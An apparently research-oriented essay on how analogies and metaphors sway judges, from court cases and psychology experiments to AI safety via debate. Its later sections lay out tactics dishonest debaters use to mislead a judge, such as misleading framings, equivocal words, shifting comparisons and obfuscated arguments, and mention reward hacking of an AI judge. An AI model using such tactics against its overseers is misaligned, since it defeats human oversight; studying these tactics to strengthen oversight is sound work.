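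Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, thought that lawyers rely too much on analogies. According to Weinreb, he suggested that lawyers find them "irresistible" because analogies let them reach a conclusion without reading much beyond law books. In a 2006 review of Weinreb's book, quoted in the blog post *Analogies* (2006), Posner calls reasoning by analogy in judicial opinions "a surface phenomenon". On this view, O'Brien's court should have looked at policy. It might have asked who could prevent thefts more cheaply, the company by fitting better window catches or the passenger by carrying less cash. Someone could collect evidence on that question, but not on whether a steamer is really like an inn.

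Larry Alexander goes further and says that analogical reasoning in law "does not really exist". Like the philosophers who read good analogies as deductive arguments, he thinks a general principle supports the conclusion. Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin think a court judge can either apply a rule that an earlier court laid down or decide what is best on moral and practical grounds. The innkeeper rule did not mention steamers, so they would say that O'Brien extended it for reasons of policy and that the analogy added no support of its own.

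Yet Sherwin (2006) sees a benefit in looking for analogies, even if the practice has no other merit. Past cases give court judges a broader view and help them foresee what a proposed rule would do. In the Adams case, the comparison with the sleeping car made the court consider who else would have to pay if the rule were too broad.

Brewer's approach is the most practical of the five for a judge who lacks expertise. The judge can ask for a rule and a reason for the rule, then try both on a second case. Sherwin's point is a good argument for always asking for that second case.

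### The moves in HYPO and CATO

In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland turned this kind of argument into a computer program called HYPO, which Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, describe. HYPO compared disputes over trade secrets, and its authors meant it for fields that may lack strong causal theories. It described each case by a set of dimensions, such as how widely a company had disclosed its secret, and built arguments in three turns:

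1. One side cites a precedent that it won, or that a similar party won, and names the features that the precedent shares with the new case.
2. The other side distinguishes the precedent, or offers a counterexample, meaning a precedent that also resembles the new case but had the opposite outcome.
3. The first side replies, for instance by distinguishing the counterexample.

Ashley and Vincent Aleven later developed CATO, which taught law students to argue in this way. CATO described cases by simpler features called factors, each favouring one side, and grouped these factors under more general legal issues. The grouping helped students emphasise or downplay a difference between cases. For example, a student could emphasise the missing lock on a sleeping berth by linking it to the general issue of whether the passenger could rely on the company for protection.

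The Adams case fits the same pattern, although neither program dealt with it:

| Feature | Inn | Steamboat stateroom | Sleeping-car berth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller pays for a place to sleep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private room with a lock | Yes | Yes | No |
| One business takes full charge of the traveller | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carries the traveller somewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owner pays without proof of negligence | Yes | In dispute | No |

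Adams cites the inn, which shares the first three features with the stateroom. The company replies that an inn doesn't travel, and offers the sleeping car as a counterexample. Adams answers that a sleeping-car berth has no lock and that the car is only an extra service on somebody else's train.

HYPO ranked one precedent above another only if it shared with the new case every feature that the other shared, and at least one more. Only the inn matches the stateroom in having a lock, and only the sleeping car matches it in carrying passengers. HYPO would therefore leave the two unranked, and a person would have to decide which feature matters more.

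These turns would work well against the ship argument. After the dishonest debater cites the ship, the honest debater distinguishes it by the density of steel and offers the flooded wooden boat as a counterexample. The dishonest debater then has to explain the wooden boat but cannot do so.

But HYPO and CATO had an advantage that a debate lacks, because their designers listed the relevant features beforehand. In an open debate, the debaters often disagree about which features are relevant. If neither debater had mentioned density, a judge who knew no physics could have read all three turns without noticing that the most important row was missing.

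### When the verdict changes the analogy

Written opinions usually present the comparison before the verdict. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that the verdict can also influence the comparison.

Researchers gave 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, an invented libel case. An investor named Smith had posted a negative message about a software company, Quest, on an online message board. Quest's share price collapsed and the company went bankrupt. Quest compared the Internet to a newspaper, which libel law covers, while Smith compared it to a telephone system, which libel law does not cover. They also disagreed about five other points, including whether the message was well founded and why Smith had posted it.

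Before the students heard about the case, they rated each comparison on a scale from −5 to 5. They found both mildly convincing, with average ratings between 0.82 and 1.12 whichever side they later chose. Students who rated one comparison highly tended, if anything, to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.28). After they reached a verdict, the correlation was −0.65. Those who decided for Quest now favoured the newspaper comparison and rejected the telephone one, and those who decided for Smith did the reverse.

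Although the 48 students in the main analysis split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, three quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their initial views of the analogies did not predict their verdicts (a correlation of −0.03), so it seems unlikely that most of them started with a favourite analogy and reached the verdict it supported.

Holyoak and Simon also tested whether the students were just justifying a decision they had already made. They told some students to wait to decide until another judge had ruled in a related case, and to rate the arguments in the meantime. These ratings had already shifted about as far as they would after the verdict. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the shift starts early, because these students had just stated which way they were leaning. But six of the 30 later changed sides, which suggests that not all of the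 leanings were firm decisions.

In another experiment, some students read that Smith had a history of honest concern for the companies he invested in, and others read that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. Smith's past had little bearing on whether his message was well founded or what had caused the collapse, but it changed students' views on both. Their views of the newspaper and telephone comparisons shifted in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.12). The experiment is therefore at most suggestive evidence that an attack on someone's character can make an unrelated analogy look better.

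The same students then decided a dispute about staff bonuses at an online information company, in which one side compared the company to a newspaper and the other to a telephone company. Students who had preferred the newspaper comparison in the libel case tended to prefer it again (a correlation of 0.45). Of those who had decided for Quest, 72% now sided with the party that cited the newspaper, compared with 44% of those who had decided for Smith, though this difference wasn't significant either. Someone who judges many debates in a row might carry a comparison from one to the next in the same way.

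None of the experiments left the analogies out, so they can't show how much the analogies affected the verdicts. But they give an auditor a reason to distrust a judge who says afterwards that a comparison was decisive, since the judge may have come to like the comparison because it fitted the answer. Ratings of the comparison collected before the debate, and again before the verdict, would be more informative.

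### AI models as court judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied how AI models decide legal cases after reading arguments from two sides. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one court judge had dissented, so that competent people had disagreed about the answer. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model set-ups, most built on models from 2025, then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner.

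Each advocate argued both sides of every case, so each would win half the time if argument quality made no difference. On average, the better advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive one, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The researchers sorted the arguments into four types: the wording of the law, its purpose, its fit with the legal system as a whole, and precedent. Across all the AI judges, submissions that opened with a precedent had about 26% higher odds of winning than those that opened with the wording of the law, with the other types held constant. But when precedent was the *main* argument, the odds were about 22% lower than when the wording was. Three set-ups, two of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1, were instead less likely to side with a submission that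 opened with a precedent.

Suttle and Lillis warn against reading these figures as advice. An advocate can cite a good precedent only if one exists, and a side that has one probably has a stronger case anyway. The labels are also rough. An AI model assigned them, and on a sample of 50 submissions its labels matched the researchers' reference labels 70% of the time for the opening argument and only 50% for the main one. A further problem for debate is that the study can't show how AI judges respond to analogies as such, because an advocate can cite a precedent purely as an authority, without comparing any facts.

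Its findings about reliability apply more directly. The researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between the strongest and the weakest advocate. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. It changed most often with GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, which had seemed the least persuadable judge in the main experiment. When that model was given an argument for one side only, it changed its original decision in 82% of trials. It had seemed hard to persuade mainly because it couldn't distinguish the stronger of two arguments from the weaker.

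Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, little better than chance, so their legal training did not produce a clear standard to measure the models against. Both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the AI judges were probably responding to something that the graduates didn't consider important.

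### What courts have that debates lack

O'Brien could not ignore the sleeping-car decision, because it came from his own court. A court is expected to follow its precedents or explain why they don't apply, even when it would now prefer a different result. Schauer's textbook *Thinking Like a Lawyer* separates precedent from analogy, since lawyers can choose their analogies but not the precedents that bind them. The judge of a debate isn't bound by any comparison. Fairness may require courts to treat similar cases alike, but it gives a debate judge no reason to expect ice to behave like a ship.

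Precedents are also public. Either side in the Adams case could look up the sleeping-car decision, read all of it and search the same volumes for a better one. Lawyers choose the precedents that suit them but can't change the facts, while a debater who invents a source, such as the imaginary town ruined by a rent cap, can make the facts fit the argument. Debate rules could require sources that both sides can inspect, though an honest debater would then lose some useful invented examples.

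Adams's claim went before the trial court, an intermediate court called the General Term, and the Court of Appeals. Weinreb points out that lawyers rebut each other's arguments, court judges often have to explain their decisions, and panels of other judges review those decisions. Debate training has no higher court to correct a judge who keeps falling for the same sort of comparison, unless the designer adds a review before the verdict becomes a reward.

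Law and factual debate also differ in what makes an answer right. Weinreb notes that legal reasoning has no test comparable to whether a doctor's patient recovers or an engineer's bridge stands. When the Court of Appeals decided to treat a steamer like an inn, its decision made steamboat companies in New York liable for such thefts. In a factual debate, the judge's decision doesn't affect the right answer, such as whether the water in a glass will fall.

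Legal disputes also contain factual questions of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes copyright lawsuits against the makers of image generators such as Midjourney. The plaintiffs called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics replied that the systems store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A court can decide whether copyright law should treat a generator like a collage tool, but precedent can't settle whether the generator stores copies, so someone has to examine the system.

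Because of this difference, researchers who study debate can use questions whose answers they already know and count how often a comparison leads the judge to the wrong answer, which researchers who study courts can't do for a comparison like the floating inn.

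## What psychology has found about the pull of comparisons

A comparison can change people's minds by giving them a reason, or merely by making an answer easier to picture. To tell these apart, psychologists give everyone the same facts, change only the comparison, and see whether people decide differently. In most of these experiments, participants read only one side and were asked about policies with no agreed right answer, so the results apply only indirectly to debate.

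### Vividness and evidential strength

A message is vivid if it is concrete, easy to picture or emotionally striking. Its evidential strength depends on how much more likely the judge would be to hear it if the answer were right than if the answer were wrong. Bayes' rule states this exactly. If *E* is what the judge hears, then

odds after = odds before × P(*E* | right) / P(*E* | wrong).

Suppose a judge thinks two answers equally likely, and one debater offers a striking comparison. If debaters could find such a comparison for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the fraction would be 1.125, and the judge should move only from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose a measurement comes out a certain way for 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. That result should move the judge to 90%, even if it is a dull number in a table. (These percentages are only for illustration.)

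Evidence can be both vivid and strong, as melting an ice cube in front of the judge would be. A vivid comparison can also help a judge follow a sound argument, as the cup of water does for the ice cube. But judges can be misled if they treat vividness as a sign that an answer is right, because a debater with the wrong answer can usually be vivid too.

### A crisis that resembles Munich

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich studied resemblances that have no evidential strength. Students read one of two versions of an invented crisis, in which a large country threatened a small democratic one, and chose how the United States should respond. The versions differed in incidental details. In the first, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the second, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing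 was in Dean Rusk Hall. Dean Rusk was also the name of the Secretary of State during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention.

The name of a hall has no bearing on whether intervention would work. But the first set of details recalls the Second World War and the Munich agreement of 1938, which people often cite as a warning against giving in to aggressors. The second set recalls Vietnam, a standard warning against getting involved.

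Nobody told the students in Gilovich's experiment that the crisis was like either war. This matters for debate because an opponent can attack an explicit claim that a melting ice cube is like a sinking ship. A debater who only describes the ice in a ship's vocabulary, saying that it "founders" as its air escapes, might gain some of the same advantage without claiming that the two are alike. The experiment can't show that this would work on a factual question, though, because a choice between foreign policies has no correct answer to check against.

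### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor can introduce a comparison in a single word. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 a year, and then said what Addison should do.

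Among the students who read about crime described as a beast, 74% suggested enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, compared with 56% of those who read about it described as a virus. The rest suggested reforms, such as better schools or a stronger economy. The researchers had asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. All of them wanted to capture the beast, or to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students apparently carried these remedies over to crime.

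Four more experiments, run online, varied how the reader met the metaphor:

| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several phrases throughout the report | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Nowhere; readers first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
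| 5 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

Many people in the second experiment simply asked for more police, who might deter crime as well as punish it. When the researchers sorted these answers with a follow-up question, the gap widened to 59% against 37%. The third experiment suggests that the word "beast" has to describe crime to have an effect, and that just having a beast in mind isn't enough.

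In the last two experiments, people chose whether to investigate the schools, the economy, the police or the prisons. The metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end, even though a closing metaphor was fresher in memory. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that people use a metaphor to interpret what they read afterwards. For example, the phrase "defense systems have weakened" may suggest walls to someone thinking of a beast and immunity to someone thinking of a virus. If the same holds in debates, a comparison will influence the judge more in an opening statement than in a closing one.

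In the experiments with a metaphor, only 3% to 15% of readers named it when asked which part of the report had influenced them most. Most chose the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore call the metaphor's influence covert. But a gap of 18 points could arise if fewer than one reader in five changed their answer, so most of those who credited the figures may have been right. This makes the evidence for covert influence weaker than it may seem.

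But leaving out the readers who named the metaphor did not change the results. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, also found an effect among people who couldn't remember the metaphor. An auditor who relied on judges' reports of what had persuaded them could miss an influence like this.

### The failed replications and the reply

In the 2011 experiments, the choice of metaphor appeared to affect readers' answers more than their politics did. Changing the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points in the second and fourth experiments, while Republicans' answers differed from other readers' by 8 points.

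Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce the effect and could not. They added a neutral version of the report that called crime "a problem", and versions without the report's other figurative phrases, so that "in good shape" became "secure". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's views both before and after they read the report.

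Participants ranked five policies, three of which the researchers classed as enforcement. Each person's score was the number of enforcement policies among their top two, from 0 to 2. The averages after reading were:

| Experiment | People | Problem | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in Dutch | 253 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2, in English | 259 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 3, in English | 252 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
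| 4, in English | 1,026 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

The metaphor made no significant difference in any of the experiments, with or without the other figurative phrases. Reading about crime raised the average from 1.16 to 1.44 in the first experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second, whichever version people read.

The first three experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth experiment.

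Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, as closer to reform than to enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 on average in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier studies and counted it as enforcement.

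Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the 350 people in the fourth experiment who had read one of the metaphors in the original report with 526 new participants. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 20% of those who read about a beast and 32% of those who read about a virus. If that option counts as enforcement, the virus metaphor seems to increase support for enforcement, the reverse of the original finding. If it counts as reform, 34.0% of the beast readers and 29.6% of the virus readers chose enforcement, a difference in the direction the original finding predicts.

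Whether that last difference is statistically significant depends on the analysis. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, well short of significance. The published value of 0.041 comes from a model that adjusts for age, politics and other characteristics, and allows the metaphor's effect to differ between men and women. That model's estimated effect for men is close to zero.

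A second new experiment gives better evidence because it dropped the ambiguous option. The researchers asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor (*p* = 0.039). This 7.6-point gap is less than half the size of the gaps found in 2011, and much smaller than the gap of about 22 points between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment.

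By an ordinary power calculation, an experiment needs about 660 people for each metaphor to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Steen and colleagues' largest had about 350. So their results don't rule out a small effect, but they make the 2011 figures look too high. A designer should probably assume that one loaded word might sway a judge by a few percentage points.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also object to the neutral version. Replacing "beast" with "problem" removes a metaphor, but it also makes the description less vivid and changes its meaning in other ways. Comparing debates with and without an analogy raises the same difficulty. A literal replacement may well be duller or leave out something the analogy explained, in which case the two debates differ in more than the analogy.

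### Inferences that people remember as facts

A comparison may also change what people believe they have read. Blanchette and Dunbar (2002) had people read about a current issue, such as legalising marijuana, together with a comparison to an earlier case, such as Prohibition. In a later memory test, people often said they recognised statements that had never been in the text about the current issue but that they could have inferred from the comparison. Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen (2005) found that analogies altered people's memory of an argument about gay rights, a subject on which many readers already have firm opinions.

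A judge who made this mistake about the ship argument might remember the dishonest debater saying that the melted cube takes up less room in the glass, when in fact the judge supplied that missing step by analogy with the sunken hull. The honest debater would have had no reason to rebut it, because it isn't in the transcript.

These experiments measured memory rather than verdicts, so they don't show how often such an error would change a decision. Unlike people in a memory test, a judge may also be able to catch the error by rereading the transcript, if the judge thinks to look.

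### Why the better comparison may not come to mind

A judge can catch a false analogy by thinking of a third case, as Walton's third critical question suggests, but only if the right case comes to mind. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) studied when this happens. People read a set of stories, and about a week later they read new ones and wrote down any earlier story the new ones reminded them of.

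In one of the stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrow has no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her own, and he promises not to shoot at her again. One new story had the same plot but different characters. In it, a warlike country fires badly aimed missiles at a small neighbour, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. Another had similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who later shoots her with an arrow fitted with them.

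Stories with similar characters were much better at reminding people of the original. But when the same people judged how well one story supported conclusions about another, they preferred stories with the same plot.

This is partly reassuring for a debate judge, because people can recognise a structural match when they see both cases, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. But a judge who hears about the hollow ship will more readily think of other ships than of a cup of water tipped into a glass, so the honest debater has to raise that comparison.

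### How large the effects are on average

A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect. Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), which covers studies from 1983 to 2000, and a meta-analysis by Van Stee (2018) both found that metaphorical messages persuade people more than literal ones. For studies from 2001 to 2015, the average effect was a correlation of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that the metaphor persuaded about 54.5% of its readers and the literal version persuaded about 45.5%.

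Sopory and Dillard compared six explanations of why metaphors persuade and found the most support for the idea that a metaphor helps the audience organise the arguments in a message. This fits Thibodeau and Boroditsky's finding that a metaphor in the last sentence had no effect, because by then readers had nothing left to organise. Metaphors made speakers seem only slightly more dynamic (a correlation of 0.06), and no more competent (−0.01) or better in character (−0.02). Ignoring the debaters' charm would therefore do little to protect a judge from their metaphors.

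Some comparisons use no metaphorical words. A news report that covers an election only by who is ahead in the polls treats it as a race, even if the word "race" never appears. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled political experiments with 34,783 participants. Framing through metaphorical words and framing through concepts both changed beliefs and attitudes, but framing through concepts had the larger effect. A rule against figurative language would therefore not cover the more persuasive kind. The larger effect may not come from the comparison alone, because a report on the polls also gives readers different information from a report on policies. The two versions of the Addison report, by contrast, contained the same figures.

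Research on vividness in general has a similar history. Taylor and Thompson (1982) reviewed the existing experiments and found little support for the common belief that vivid information influences judgement more, but a later meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola (2016) found that vivid messages are more persuasive on average. Neither review justifies assuming that the more vivid debater will usually win.

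The effects also vary a lot around the averages. *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* compared literal and metaphorical arguments about vaccines. The metaphors affected how easy people found the arguments to understand, but had no detectable effect on whether people agreed with them (*p* = 0.956).

Steen and colleagues suggest that people may use a metaphor only when they need it to understand a subject, and most people may already have a clear idea of what crime is. The judge in a debate may not know what happens to displaced water, and so might rely on the comparison more than readers of the Addison report did. But someone who knows little about a subject may also fail to see what a comparison is meant to show. In the pooled studies, the effect varied with how familiar the audience was with the target. That is a good reason to test judges on unfamiliar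 subjects instead of relying on an average from studies of politics and advertising.

The averages could also underestimate how persuasive comparisons are in debate. The researchers in these studies usually wrote and tested only one or two metaphors, but a trained debater can generate many comparisons and use the one most likely to win. The best of twenty comparisons may be much more persuasive than the average one.

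### Explanations written by AI

Recent experiments on AI explanations have looked at style more broadly. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. (By "narrative" the title means an explanation in prose, and none of the conditions tested stories or analogies as such.)

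The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. But people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so even a plain explanation can mislead people. The extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. The set-up resembles consultancy more than debate, because nobody argued against the AI's prediction.

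Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, gave 98 people 40 factual claims to check and offered advice in eight rhetorical styles. Accuracy rose most with step-by-step explanations and with plain statements of the evidence. But people most liked a style that offered plausible, loosely related context, which helped them less. Each style always came with the same five claims, so the claims may explain some of the differences. None of the eight styles was an analogy, a metaphor or a story. Still, if judges can prefer advice that helps them less, a designer shouldn't use their satisfaction to measure whether a comparison was useful.

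### When someone answers back

Debaters also use analogies to attack each other's arguments, as when someone dismisses a plan as rearranging the deckchairs on the *Titanic*. These rebuttal analogies can backfire. In experiments by Whaley and Wagner (2000), people who read a rebuttal analogy liked its author less and thought of more objections than people who read the same rebuttal without one. An honest debater who answers a misleading analogy with a mocking one could therefore lose the judge's goodwill despite being right.

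The vaccination study also included undercutting arguments, which attack the step from a reason to a conclusion, and rebutting arguments, which support the opposite conclusion. Metaphors affected agreement no more in these counterarguments than in ordinary arguments. This is some evidence that replying with a metaphor isn't especially persuasive, though about 200 participants would be too few to detect a small effect.

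Very few experiments besides Holyoak and Simon's let the audience hear rival comparisons. In a preliminary study for their 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky described two city officials, one of whom called crime a virus and the other a beast. Readers guessed which policy each official supported. They mostly matched patrols and prison sentences to the official who called crime a beast, and jobs, schools and neighbourhood watch to the one who called it a virus. People can evidently work out what two metaphors imply when they see them together.

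The researchers didn't ask which policy these readers preferred themselves, so the study can't show whether a second metaphor cancels the effect of the first. No one in the crime experiments challenged a metaphor directly, either. An opponent might have pointed out that killing a beast ends the danger, while jailing one burglar leaves the others free.

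## Why a false analogy can be hard to answer in a debate

Unlike the crime experiments, a debate includes an opponent who gains by attacking a misleading comparison. There are good reasons to expect such attacks to keep the judge from being misled.

### The case for relying on the opponent

The honest debater needs only one critical disanalogy and can often state it briefly. Against the ship argument, the honest debater can reply that the water in the dock falls because steel is denser than water, and melted ice isn't. This reply is less than half as long as the argument. The dishonest debater can't repair the comparison by choosing another ship, because any ship that lowers the water by sinking must be denser than water.

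A debate can also narrow a dispute to a question the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater that writes a large change to a computer program and an opponent that looks for bugs. They argue about one function, then one step in it, and finally which version of a software library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. The argument about the ship could narrow in the same way to whether melted ice sinks.

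Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove a similar result in a simple mathematical model. The world is a list of features, the right answer depends on some of them, and the debaters take turns, revealing the true value of one feature per turn. If each debater has *N* turns and the answer depends on at most *N* features, the honest debater can reveal them all, whatever the opponent does, and the judge reaches the right answer. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the judge can end up completely wrong.

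The ship argument fails because of a single feature, density, so one turn should be enough to rebut it if the judge already knows how each feature bears on the answer, as the judge in the model does. A real judge may hear that steel is denser than water and not know why that matters. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

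Carro and colleagues found that people correct some of their mistakes by following a debate, so opposition does help. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, gave a broader reason for trying the method when Daniel Filan interviewed her on a podcast in 2021. She saw little hope of supervising such AI systems at all unless people favour the truth at least slightly when two equally able debaters argue for opposite answers.

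### What happened in the physics debates

In 2019 and 2020 Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues tested debate with people in every role. Debaters who understood physics argued for opposite answers to questions such as the ice cube puzzle, and judges who knew less physics picked the winner. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

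At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. This didn't work reliably, even with intelligent and motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. The researchers therefore looked for the tactics that helped dishonest debaters and changed the rules to block them. They didn't study analogies as such or measure how often each tactic succeeded. But a debater could use an analogy for each of these tactics, as the ship argument can illustrate.

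Dishonest debaters often controlled how the judge approached the question by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making true statements within that breakdown. Honest debaters found this hard to rebut, especially when the dishonest debater had gone first. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's case than when they were building their own.

An analogy can set up such a framework in a sentence. Once the judge thinks of the ice as a ship, the obvious questions are what keeps it afloat and what happens when the air gets out. The honest debater can answer both truthfully without mentioning the weight of the displaced water. The honest debater could replace the framework by starting again with the cup of water, but that takes words, and the dishonest debater can use just as many to repeat the story of the ship.

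The statements in the framework may all be true and still imply something false. Suppose the dishonest debater correctly says that air keeps a steel ship afloat, that a flooded ship sinks and the water in the dock falls, and that an ice cube with a bubble loses its air when it melts. The mistake is in the step from the ship in the dock to the ice cube in the glass, and the judge may take that step without prompting. If the rules allow the honest debater to challenge only one statement at a time, they have no false statement to challenge. If they spell out the missing step to deny it, they may seem to be attacking something nobody said. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let debaters also argue about whether the statements, taken together, support the answer.

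Requiring debaters to state only facts would not prevent this. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true statements to suggest rumours that the statements didn't establish. Twelve of the 14 AI models they tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Liu and colleagues told debaters to keep to the facts of a detective story, but rhetorical techniques still shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

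### Words that change their meaning

Dishonest debaters also used words that could mean two things. For example, a debater could claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent questions either claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Each claim is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but adding the two totals then counts 5 twice.

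In the physics debates, one such phrase was "the iceberg". A dishonest debater argued that an iceberg with an air bubble displaces more water once the air escapes, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, because it settles lower. But the air had also taken up space below the waterline, so the total displacement stays the same and nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't grow. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack. An honest debater with 250 characters had trouble explaining the switch to a judge who was still learning what displacement was.

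A dishonest debater could use "goes down" in the same way in the ship argument. The debater says that once the air escapes, the ice goes down just as the ship does. If asked whether that is true, the debater answers that the ice no longer sticks up above the surface. When asked why this should lower the water, the debater points to the ship, which went down to the bottom of the dock.

The word "like" is even more flexible. A debater can use the ship as proof and then, when challenged, say that it was only an illustration and that no comparison is perfect. Judges in the physics debates were told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying or misleading them should lose. That rule is hard to apply to an analogy, because the dishonest debater can admit that the two cases differ without admitting to having misled anyone. Barnes and Christiano introduced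 cross-examination to make debaters commit to one meaning.

### Moving the judge's attention

When an opponent questioned a weak point, dishonest debaters pretended not to understand the question, called it too vague to answer, or asked a new question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Often, both debaters ended up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

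A judge can't solve this just by reading more carefully. As Barnes explained to Filan, when two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand and each says the other has made a mistake, you don't know which alleged mistake to examine. Suppose the honest debater says steel is denser than meltwater and offers the cup of water as a better comparison. The dishonest debater replies that the cup has no air bubble and never melts. Both debaters have now pointed out a real difference between a source and the ice cube. Only the difference in density matters, but a judge who doesn't know what determines the water level may count one objection against each side.

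The dishonest debater can also escape a rebuttal by changing the source of the analogy. After losing the argument about the ship, they can bring up a rubber ring that sinks when punctured. The flaw is the same, since that kind of rubber is denser than water, but the honest debater has to explain it again for the new object.

Kovařík and Carey model this kind of delay with a fact that makes the right answer look wrong until a second fact explains it away. The judge considers the two facts equally unlikely, so at first neither affects the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the first fact, the estimate falls to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the second. In harder versions, the honest debater needs several turns to undo one of the dishonest debater's. If the debate ends first, or the judge loses patience, the wrong answer wins.

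Strict length limits only partly solve the problem, because they restrict both debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from an AI judge, tested limits of up to 150 words. The limits stopped one way of exploiting the judge and made training more stable, but they could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth.

### Flaws that the honest debater can't find

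In all the examples so far, the honest debater knows what is wrong. Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they could not fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. In these arguments, the dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. Fairly quick tests show that it is not prime, so smaller primes must divide it, but finding those primes is much harder. A dishonest debater who says that no smaller prime divides it can split this into two claims: no such prime is less than some number *X*, and none is *X* or greater. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to find a factor to say which.

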